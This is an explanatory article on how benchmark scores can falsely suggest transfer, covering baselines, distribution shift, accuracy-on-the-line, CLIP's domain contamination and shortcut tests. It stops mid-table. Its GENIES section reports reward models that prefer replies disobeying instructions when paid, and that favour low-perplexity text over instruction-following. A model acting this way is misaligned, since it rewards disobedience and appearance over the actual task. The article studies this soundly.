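# False signs of transfer in benchmark evaluations: distribution shift, shared pretraining, contamination, leaked labels and easy metrics

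## What a claim of transfer asserts and what can imitate it

In machine learning, transfer means that something a model learned on one task makes it better at another. Researchers mostly look for it with benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, adopted by a research community as a shared standard for comparison. The metric summarizes a model's successes and failures in a single number, often the percentage of correct answers. In a typical claim of transfer, a team trains a model on mathematics problems, gets a good score on a programming benchmark, and concludes that the mathematics helped. Sometimes that is true, but several other things can produce the same score, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

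Models reach such a test after at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller and more specific dataset, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Where a program can check the answer, the reward needs no human judge. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, use a simple version of this for mathematics. They prompt the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A rule gives 1 if the last boxed answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 if it is not, regardless of the reasoning.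 Training then makes responses that earned a 1 more likely. Each run used 5,000 problems, a tiny number compared with the examples used in pretraining.

### Source, target and the transfer effect

The source is the task or data that the experimenter uses to train or tune the model, or to give it worked examples, in the experiment. The target is the different task or data on which someone claims transfer. Pretraining data do not count as source, but they may contain a great deal that resembles the target, and this overlap is behind many false signs of transfer.

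A claim of transfer is about two versions of one model. Take a pretrained model M₀, let M₁ be the same model after the source training, and write A(M) for a model's accuracy on the target. Then

transfer effect = A(M₁) − A(M₀)

in percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages. A(M₀) is the no-source baseline. The effect can be zero or negative: *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models with improved mathematical reasoning failed to carry the improvement to other domains, while others succeeded.

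A high target score gives only A(M₁), and measuring the effect of training also requires the untrained model's score. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics with the boxed-answer rule. It then passed 82.9% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, but the untrained model already passed 58.5%, so the effect is 24.4 percentage points. When they instead trained the same base model on open-ended chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, it reached 82.3%. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions brought it to only 62.2%. They interpret the reinforcement learning results as reasoning gains that transfer across domains. That may be right, but the other two results make it harder to attribute the gain to mathematics in particular.

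The baseline also has to come from the same measurement as the score after training, which is easy to get wrong. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and tracked its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on mathematics raised the score by 25.7 percentage points, but training on logic problems about liars and truth-tellers also raised it by 24.2, science questions by 20.8 and other puzzles by 18.2. They guess that the model was trained on a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so training on other subjects can still improve its mathematics.

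In those runs the model starts at about 40% on MATH500 and reaches 58.4% after puzzle training, while Yin and colleagues report 71.6% for the untrained model. The set-ups differ (Yang and colleagues took their figures from the log of the training run), so the 13 pp gap between 58.4% and 71.6% shouldn't be read as a loss from training. Still, a start of 40% where another team finds 72% suggests that the early scores miss many answers the model could have given. The model also starts low on GPQA, the science benchmark in Yang and colleagues' study. It scores 8 to 11% on multiple-choice questions with four options, where blind guessing would get about 25%. A model that far below chance is probably failing to give an answer that the grader can read, and part of its later rise would then come from giving readable answers more often.

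Some newer work tries to build the comparison into the benchmark. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses business tasks that depend on internal company rules no model could know from pretraining, such as one firm's own expiry date for invoices. An agent, meaning a model together with the software that lets it act, turns its experience of five practice tasks into written notes. A new agent then uses the notes on five held-out tasks, and the main result is its gain over the same agent without practice. Every agent gained between 2.59 and 16.44 percentage points, depending on the agent and the feedback it got. This definition is clean, but the benchmark includes only groups of tasks on which practice had already raised a trial agent's score by roughly 10 to 30 points, so gains of some size were partly built in.

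Across business areas, where the team did no such filtering, the results were mixed. Notes from finance tasks lowered the score on resource-planning tasks by 5.0 pp when the agent had learned from model answers, but notes from resource planning raised the finance score by 6.5 pp when the agent had learned from its own graded attempts. Each figure comes from five test tasks, so the exact sizes mean little.

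### How a target can differ from its source

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data used to test it. Training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, and test data follow another, q(x, y). The joint distribution factors into p(x)·p(y | x), or equally into p(y)·p(x | y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts this way, and *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example of each kind.

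- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs: p(x) becomes q(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons faces this shift. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
- **Label shift** is a change in how common the labels are: p(y) becomes q(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. A disease may become more common while its symptoms remain what they were. This shift can raise a score for no good reason, since a model that leans towards the diagnosis "ill" will be right more often once more of the patients are ill.
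- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label: p(x) stays and p(y | x) becomes q(y | x). People in different parts of the United States use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system may need a different word for the same drink depending on where it is.

Concept shift is hard to detect by looking at the target inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. The reverse mistake is at least as common in transfer claims. People see that the inputs look very different and assume that the model has to do something different.

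It also matters whether the target is a new task or only new data for the old one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a task as the true relation p(y | x) that a model should learn, and add that the task is set by people rather than determined by the data. Suppose every square in a dataset is red and every circle is blue. A model can then score 100% by using either shape or colour, and we can't tell which it uses from any amount of such data, including a target dataset with the same pairing of shape and colour.

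Much of a gain can disappear even when the task stays the same and only the data are new. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied agents that rewrite a "skill", a reusable document such as a checklist, after each round of practice. The paper measured each skill's gain over the same agent with no skill, both on practice tasks and on unseen tasks of the same kind. Of 21 skills that helped on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on the unseen tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

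Practice scores can be a poor guide to success on unseen tasks, as two edits from a single run show. One edit raised practice success by 2.5 percentage points and success on unseen tasks by 10 points. Another raised practice success by 5 points but lowered success on unseen tasks by 5 points, because it changed an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one into an instruction to always create one. These tasks were all of one type, and a claim of transfer across types surely needs its own measurement on the target.

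### Rival explanations

A high or improved score on the target is spurious transfer unless it was caused by something learned from the source that would also help on fresh target items. Fresh items are newly written and pose the same task without the accidental features of the old test set. A positive transfer effect can be spurious, because the subtraction establishes only that the score changed, not why.

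Five things commonly imitate transfer. Source and target may share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of the task. Pretraining may already have covered the target, so the source training taught the model little that was new. The training data may have included target items or their equivalents, which is contamination. The correct answers may have leaked, so the model can find them without doing the task. Or the metric may be so easy that a model can score well with very little ability.

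Shared shortcuts can arise from ordinary data collection. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease. If a second company had also recruited its controls on a campus, the classifier would probably have done well on its data too, and the result would have looked like transfer between two independent studies.

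Subtracting the no-source baseline removes part of the problem. If the model answered a target question correctly before the source training because the question was in its pretraining data, the question counts in both terms and cancels. But the subtraction cannot remove a change in how well the model exploits such an advantage. After source training, the model may complete an answer it had only partly memorized before. It may also have learned from the source to choose the longest option, which happens to raise its score on the target, or the source data may contain target items.

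Pretraining is the hardest of these to assess. As Mucsányi and colleagues point out, an experiment that starts from a pretrained model also brings in the whole pretraining dataset, and outsiders usually know little about its contents. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a test dataset partly by its separation from the training data. For most large models, only the developer could check this separation.

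If a model works, whether its success comes from transfer seems not to matter to its users. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose training data cover everyone in the world. It never has to generalise to a new person, and its users are perfectly happy. The distinction does matter to somebody who wants to know whether to spend money on the source training, or whether the model will cope with a task that pretraining did not cover.

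In a borderline case, a model learns from the source to put its answer in a box and does the same on fresh target items. This is real transfer by the definition above, but it is transfer of a formatting habit, so reporting it as better reasoning overstates the result.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a team tunes a model on mathematics word problems and holds back 400 of them as a source test. The target test is 100 science questions with four options each. The team runs both tests before and after tuning, with the same prompts and grading.

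| Test set | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 400 items | 240 (60%) | 360 (90%) | +30 pp |
| Target, 100 items | 55 (55%) | 70 (70%) | +15 pp |
| Pooled, 500 items | 295 (59%) | 430 (86%) | +27 pp |

Pooled accuracy mostly reflects the source test, which supplies four fifths of the items. If the target score had stayed at 55%, pooled accuracy would still have risen to 83%. A reader who saw only the 86% would greatly overestimate how well the model does on science.

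On the target itself the transfer effect is 15 pp. That is a net figure of 15 questions, and the tuned model might have gained 20 and lost 5. Blind guessing would get about 25 of the 100 right, so neither 55 nor 70 is a count of questions that the model knew how to answer. And any of the five rivals could have supplied some of the 15, or all of them. How much of the 15 pp is transfer? The checks that bear on this come in the following order:

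1. Test on target data that other people collected, or that come from another place or a later time.
2. Test on data that break one suspected shortcut and leave the task intact.
3. Separate what the source training added from what pretraining had already supplied.
4. Search the training data for target items and for rewordings of them.
5. Measure how far exposure to those items raised the target score.
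6. Look for routes by which the correct answers could have leaked.
7. Find out how high a model can score on the metric without doing the task.
8. Report source and target separately, each over its own number of items.

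## Testing on natural distribution shift

The first check uses target data from other people, other places or later times. Such a shift is natural because nobody altered the data to make the model fail. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) contrast it with a synthetic shift, where someone modifies an existing test set, for example by adding noise or blur to the images. They prefer natural shifts because these are closer to the data a model will be used on.

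Most of this research uses images, and a lot of it starts from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. ObjectNet has photographs of everyday objects with random backgrounds and viewpoints. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has paintings, patterns and other renditions of 200 of the classes. When data are labelled by date or source, researchers need only hold out the later years, or one hospital, for testing.

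The source and target tests need the same set of labels, so researchers usually keep only the classes that occur in both. The target items also need correct answers. Researchers can avoid collecting these answers by estimating target accuracy from the source data, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. But Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that part of a shift in text may involve factors the model has no access to, such as who wrote or labelled the texts. An estimate that ignores this part can be too optimistic.

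Models usually score lower on the new data. According to Fang and colleagues, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, although people do about equally well on both sets. It is hard to tell from a single model's results whether a 12-point drop is large for that model.

### The accuracy line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, answered this by comparing more than 3,000 models. They trained models of many kinds on the same source data, tested each on held-out source items and on target items, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On most of the shifts they tried, the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives four examples, with R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

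| Source | What differs in the target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New photographs, same collection procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | Pictures from another collection, same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras at other locations | 66 | 0.881 |

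The 66 wildlife models had all been pretrained on ImageNet. Another 63 models, trained from scratch, followed a different line and fit it much less closely, with an R² of 0.536.

The line usually runs below the diagonal, so models do worse on the target than on the source by a predictable amount. In tests on CIFAR-10, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which label a picture by its most similar training examples, fell on the same line as modern networks.

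A higher source score normally leads to a higher target score, at least when the target is new data for the same task. If a team claims transfer because its new training method raises both scores, the higher source score is enough to explain the higher target score.

One exception is Camelyon17, a medical dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, in which the task is to detect tumour. The target images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the source scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the target. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On a shift like this, one model's good result is weak evidence that another will do well, even if their source scores are identical. Miller and colleagues also found weak correlations for some synthetic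 shifts, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 images.

### Effective robustness

Where the line holds, it can serve as a baseline. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy.

Researchers fit the line on a transformed scale, because accuracy cannot go above 100% and a straight line through raw percentages would run into that limit. A common choice is the log-odds, or logit. For an accuracy p between 0 and 1,

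logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This stretches the scale near its ends. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. (Miller and colleagues use the probit, which is based on the normal distribution and behaves very similarly.) The fit takes a set of baseline models and finds the slope w and intercept b that best satisfy

logit(target accuracy) = w · logit(source accuracy) + b

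For a new model one puts in its source accuracy, reads off the predicted log-odds on the target, and converts back to a percentage.

As an invented example, suppose the line has w = 1 and b = −0.57. A model that scores 75% on the source has log-odds of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. The line predicts log-odds of 1.10 − 0.57 = 0.53 on the target, or 63%. For a model that scores 90% on the source, the log-odds are 2.20 on the source and a predicted 1.63 on the target, or 84%.

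| Model | Source | Target | Predicted target | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 63% | 63% | 12 pp | 0 pp |
| B | 75% | 69% | 63% | 6 pp | +6 pp |
| C | 90% | 84% | 84% | 6 pp | 0 pp |

B and C both lose 6 points, but only B does better than we would expect from its source score, so a drop means little without the source score.

Effective robustness and the transfer effect measure different things. Suppose that C is model A after more training on the source. Its target score has risen by 21 points, which is a large transfer effect, but its effective robustness is still zero. The improvement carried over to the new data at the usual rate, so the zero doesn't mean that the training failed, only that there is no sign it made the model unusually robust. To compute effective robustness, a team needs the source and target scores of many baseline models with a wide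 range of accuracy, not just the scores of its own two models.

### CLIP and the question of what it had seen

The best-known use of the measure is on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with the text that accompanies them on the web. The original CLIP models learned from 400 million image-text pairs. To classify a picture, the user gives the model captions such as "a photo of a payphone" and picks the one that the model scores as the best match. A CLIP model can therefore classify ImageNet images without training on ImageNet, which is called zero-shot use.

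CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, where ordinary models lost 12, and they scored far above the trend line for ImageNet-trained models on several other shifted test sets. Years of research on robust training had produced nothing comparable. An attractive explanation was that learning from language gives a model more general representations of objects.

Fang and colleagues tested whether training with language made CLIP robust, along with four other possible causes: the size of the training set, the choice of training images, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr, so that they could train a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures. The CLIP models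 fell roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line, so the captions added little or no robustness.

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They took about 15 million captioned pictures from a collection called YFCC, kept only the class names that occurred in the captions, and trained without any language model. Accuracy was similar to CLIP's. Dataset size was already unlikely to explain CLIP's robustness, because earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. They therefore concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training data.

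*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) questioned the use of ImageNet accuracy as the source score for measuring effective robustness, because zero-shot CLIP models had never trained on ImageNet. The paper added a second source test made from YFCC images and compared CLIP models trained on YFCC with models trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-V2 as the target. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the source score, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC accuracy was used instead. In both cases, the group that looked more robust had not trained on the dataset behind the source test, so its source score was low for its ability.

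Their solution was to use both source scores at once. The line becomes a plane:

logit(target accuracy) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on source 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on source 2) + b

They fitted it to models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. For the second comparison they used LAION, a large public collection of images and text from the web. The next table gives effective robustness averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

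| Zero-shot CLIP models | ImageNet as only source | Both sources |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on YFCC | 2.59 pp | 0.77 pp |
| Trained by Shi and colleagues on LAION | 5.96 pp | 0.00 pp |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 pp | 1.30 pp |

The last row is the most convincing because the downloaded models played no part in the fit. A plane fits the models it was fitted to at least as well as a line does, whatever the true relationship is. On average the gains vanished or nearly vanished, but on ImageNet-R the OpenCLIP models kept 7.49 of their 39.80 points.

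This means that CLIP's accuracy on sketches is about what one should expect from a model that does so well on LAION pictures. Accuracy on LAION predicts accuracy on sketches much better than ImageNet accuracy does. This could be because a great variety of photographs teaches a model features that also work for drawings, or because LAION contains drawings.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) separated the two by filtering training images according to style. They started with about 200 million images from a version of LAION from which other researchers had removed near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand, along with 12,000 images from the usual test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. An image counted as natural if it kept fine textures, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified.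 They then trained classifiers on the labels and set them strictly, so that about 98% of the images accepted for a style belonged to it.

The result was LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the LAION images but as little as 0.4% of ImageNet images. The team trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size and tested them on natural images and on renditions, after removing images of the wrong style from the test sets.

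| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural tests | Accuracy on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not lower accuracy on natural pictures. The gap is somewhat smaller on the original, uncleaned tests, where accuracy on renditions was 21.98% without them in training and 40.66% with the random sample. The swap in the middle row is the cleaner experiment because the random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures.

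So most, but not all, of the apparent generalisation to drawings came from training on drawings. The tests have hundreds of classes, so 17.81% is far above chance, and some of what the model learned from photographs helped with drawings. On test sets of photographs, models trained without renditions were as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on ordinary LAION. The relative drop in performance on renditions was about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this to hold for larger training sets, which seems reasonable, though the original CLIP models used several times more data.

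They call the problem domain contamination. It can occur when the training data contains other pictures in the same style as the test pictures, even if it contains no test pictures or copies of them. Removing copies therefore doesn't solve it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed every LAION image that closely resembled a test image, and CLIP still did well, which looked like good evidence of real generalisation. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images turned out to be renditions.

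"Out of distribution" therefore describes a relation between a target and all the data a model was trained on. A sketch is out of distribution for an ImageNet classifier but in distribution for a CLIP model trained on LAION, whichever dataset the experimenter names as the source. This also applies to language models. Yin and colleagues tuned a base model on 5,000 mathematics problems, which look very different from programming exercises, but the model could already solve more than half of the exercises before this tuning.

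Shi and colleagues admit that their method needs full knowledge of the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Without that knowledge, evaluators can say that the target differs from the source, but not that it is new to the model.

### What a good fit to the line can hide

If the training data are known, the target is new, and the model scores where the line predicts, can we at least conclude that the model isn't relying on a shortcut?

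Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark is probably a poor test of reliance on shortcuts if source and target accuracy rise together across many models, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A shortcut raises accuracy on the source. If the target breaks the shortcut, the models that exploit it most should gain on the source and lose on the target, so the two accuracies should stop rising together. If they still rise together, the shortcuts probably still work on the target. The team derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the line, so they consider those benchmarks misspecified, meaning unsuitable for their intended use.

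*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs had picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. As with the blood test whose healthy samples came from students, new data with the same flaw would not expose the problem. The model could keep missing the untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters.

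I think it helps to keep the size of this claim in view when reading it alongside Miller and colleagues.

The line still predicts accuracy well on the target that produced it, and Miller and colleagues used it only for that. The argument removes one reason to believe that models on the standard benchmarks don't use shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that they do.

In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in targets where target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per benchmark and searched for a subset of target items on which the two accuracies correlate as negatively as possible. In one case, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on detecting any abnormality in images from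 a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 target images but −0.60 on a selected 55,000, about three quarters of them, so models that did better on the source tended to do worse on that subset.

A search for the worst subset will find something bad, so the team checked the subsets on models that had played no part in the selection. They also compared them with random subsets, where the correlation stayed strongly positive, and with the most often misclassified images, where it was weak. These checks rule out some simple explanations, but they don't show that a fresh batch of X-rays would behave the same way, because the new models were tested on the same images. The size of the effect also varies a lot. On PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, only about 6% of the target showed a clearly negative correlation.

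The subsets do seem to have something in common. In a set of wildlife photographs, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out showed animals centered in the frame in daylight. A target score is worth breaking down by such conditions before trusting the average. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) compared 18 current models that answer questions about pictures. The models' ranking on questions about random objects had almost no relation to their ranking on questions about objects that the scene suggests (a rank correlation of −0.15).

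Stanford HAI's article repeats the advice to prefer benchmarks without a strong linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This advice needs some care, because a small target set or noisy labels can also weaken the correlation. A test set built to break a particular shortcut is a more direct way to check whether a model relies on it.

### Natural shift in user prompts

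For language models, a common natural shift is a change in who is asking. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. Their data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They divided the English prompts by time, type of user (how early people joined and how much they asked) and location, which gave 192 pairs of source and target.

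They tuned three open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 source sets, which produced 81 models. For every pair, they also tuned a comparison model on data from the target's own period, user group or place. Both models answered 100 target prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table's similarity score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the prompts score 0.96 against each other.

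| What changed | Pairs | Similarity of prompts | Source model lost | Source model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss in performance. That figure is the share of comparisons that the source model lost, and it doesn't measure how much worse the model's answers were. For shifts over time, the two models were fairly close.

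Prompts from different user groups resembled each other more than prompts from different periods did, yet the source model lost twice as often across groups. The design may partly explain this. In the time splits, the rival trained on prompts from the source period as well as later ones, so the two models shared much of their training data. In the other splits, they trained on separate data. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. A rival tuned on the group being tested could therefore have trained on close variants of the test prompts, even though the team kept the training and test prompts apart.

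The paper concludes that the ability to follow instructions does not transfer under these shifts, but its results can't establish that. The judge compared the source-tuned model with one tuned for the target, which measures only the gap between them. A source-tuned model could answer far better than its base model and still lose to the target-tuned model 88% of the time. To measure transfer, the judge would have to compare the source-tuned model with the untuned base model on the same prompts.

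## Testing on targeted distribution shift

A natural shift changes whatever happens to differ between two datasets, and a shortcut can still work after all of those changes. Chest X-rays from another hospital involve different machines and patients, but treated patients there may also have chest tubes, which a model can use as a shortcut for detecting disease. In a targeted shift, the researcher picks one suspected shortcut and changes the data so that it no longer works, while leaving the task the same.

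Some simple algebra shows why the look of a target is a poor guide. Suppose that a model follows a shortcut on a fraction r of the items and does the task properly on the rest, where it is right with probability c. If the shortcut gives the correct answer on a fraction s of the items, then

accuracy = r·s + (1 − r)·c

On a target where the shortcut works for a fraction s′ of the items, and which is otherwise equally hard, accuracy changes by r·(s′ − s). This change doesn't depend on the subject, the vocabulary or the style of the pictures, so even a target that looks very different causes no loss if s′ equals s. If the researcher reduces s′ to zero, accuracy falls by r·s, which gives an estimate of r. This is a simplification, since real models probably fall back on shortcuts more often when an item is hard.

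### Building the test set

The procedure has four steps.

1. Name the suspected shortcut precisely enough that someone could apply it to an item and get an answer. "The model uses surface features" is too vague, but "the model picks the longest option" will do.
2. Make items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.
3. Keep the task and its difficulty fixed. People who know the subject should still agree on the correct answer, and should find it about as easily as before.
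4. Test the model on the original and the changed version of each item, and compare the two results pair by pair. Do this both before and after the source training.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for the second step. Researchers can construct new items or select the items in an existing dataset that the shortcut doesn't solve. Selection takes less work and the items are natural, but they don't come in matched pairs. The items that the shortcut doesn't solve are different questions from the ones it does, and they may be harder for some other reason.

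The invented team's model went from 55 to 70 correct answers on 100 multiple-choice science questions after tuning on mathematics problems. Suppose the mathematics problems were also multiple-choice and the correct option was usually the longest, as it is in 90 of the science questions. The team rewords the options to make two new versions of the science test.

| Version of the 100 questions | Before tuning | After tuning | Transfer effect |
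|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct option longest in 90 | 55 | 70 | +15 pp |
| A wrong option always longest | 46 | 34 | −12 pp |
| All options equally long | 51 | 57 | +6 pp |

By the formula, the model followed the shortcut on about 10% of the questions before tuning (a loss of 9 points, divided by 0.9) and on about 40% afterwards. Tuning on the mathematics problems therefore made it choose long options more often, which accounts for much of the 15 points.

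The test in the second row is the best one for detecting the shortcut but a bad one for measuring what else the model learned, because there the shortcut leads the model to wrong answers. When the options are equally long, the shortcut can't be used to choose between them, and 6 points of improvement remain. A team that ran only the second test might wrongly conclude that tuning had made the model worse at science.

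Pairing shows how many answers changed in each direction, which the totals hide. The tuned model's 36 lost points could consist of 38 questions lost and 2 gained, which would point to the edit, or of 51 lost and 15 gained. In the second case many answers are unstable, and the team should run the original questions twice to see how many answers change without any edit. It's also worth making a version with the same amount of padding in which the correct option stays longest. If the score falls there too, the clumsy wording is the cause.

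### Different subjects, same shortcut

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found an early case of a shortcut that worked across very different subjects. They studied reward models, which developers use to train other models. A reward model reads an instruction and two responses, then picks the response that follows the instruction better. The team tuned LLaMA-30B, an open model, to judge responses to Python programming instructions, then tested it on questions about US history. It picked the right response 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

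Code and history have little in common, so transfer between them could suggest that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows an instruction. The team tested this with 69 pairs of source and target datasets. Most were "extreme shifts", in which the target merely looks very different from the source, such as code to history, easy puzzles to hard ones, or English to Spanish. The rest were "probing shifts", each designed to test for a particular wrong lesson that the model might have learned.

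One probing set offers rewards for disobedience. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. Another set asks for deliberately wrong answers, and the models still favoured the right ones. A third test pairs source data in which the better response is always shorter with target data in which it is always longer.

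These failures had something in common with the successes. In both, the tuned models tended to prefer the response that looked more like ordinary text from the internet. Perplexity measures this. For a response of n tokens (words or pieces of words), with pᵢ the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the instruction and the earlier tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

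If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Text that the model predicts well has a low perplexity.

A rule that always picks the response with the lower perplexity doesn't check whether the response follows instructions, yet it was right on 78% of the pairs in the source datasets of the extreme shifts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are harder to predict because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few to get it right. This applies to both Python and history. The rule needs no training on source data, so it also served as the no-source baseline.

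Across the 69 shifts, the tuned model tended to do well on the same shifts as this rule (a correlation of 0.7) and to fail on the same items. It agreed with the rule on 70% of the target items but with the correct answer on only 66%.

Clymer and colleagues were not convinced that the model had learned the rule itself. If it had, models trained on sources where the rule works better should copy the rule's mistakes more closely, but they found only a weak relationship (0.2). Perhaps tuning instead draws out features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, and these happen to go with low perplexity. They had only weak evidence for this as well. The 84% means much the same under either account, because neither involves judging whether a response follows the instruction.

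Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. A team that tested only on the extreme shifts would have seen steady progress. LLaMA-30B is long out of date and its particular mistakes don't predict those of current models, but an evaluation that uses only unfamiliar-looking targets still has the same weakness.

### Existing datasets as shortcut tests

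Most teams take an existing dataset for the same task and call it out-of-distribution, rather than building a probing set. Štefánik and colleagues checked how well this works for question answering in which the model copies its answer from a passage. All the models they compared had been trained on SQuAD, a popular dataset for this task. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the team trained several more.

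They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and separately by how little each model relied on five documented shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose an answer that appears near the question's words in the passage. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A fall from 80% to 76%, for instance, is a relative drop of 5%.

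Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. At τ = 0, a dataset ranks the models no better than chance. The table converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the team trained RoBERTa-Large, an older language model, on each dataset in turn and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

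| Dataset | τ with low reliance on shortcuts | Pairs in the same order | Relative drop of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% | 15.28% |
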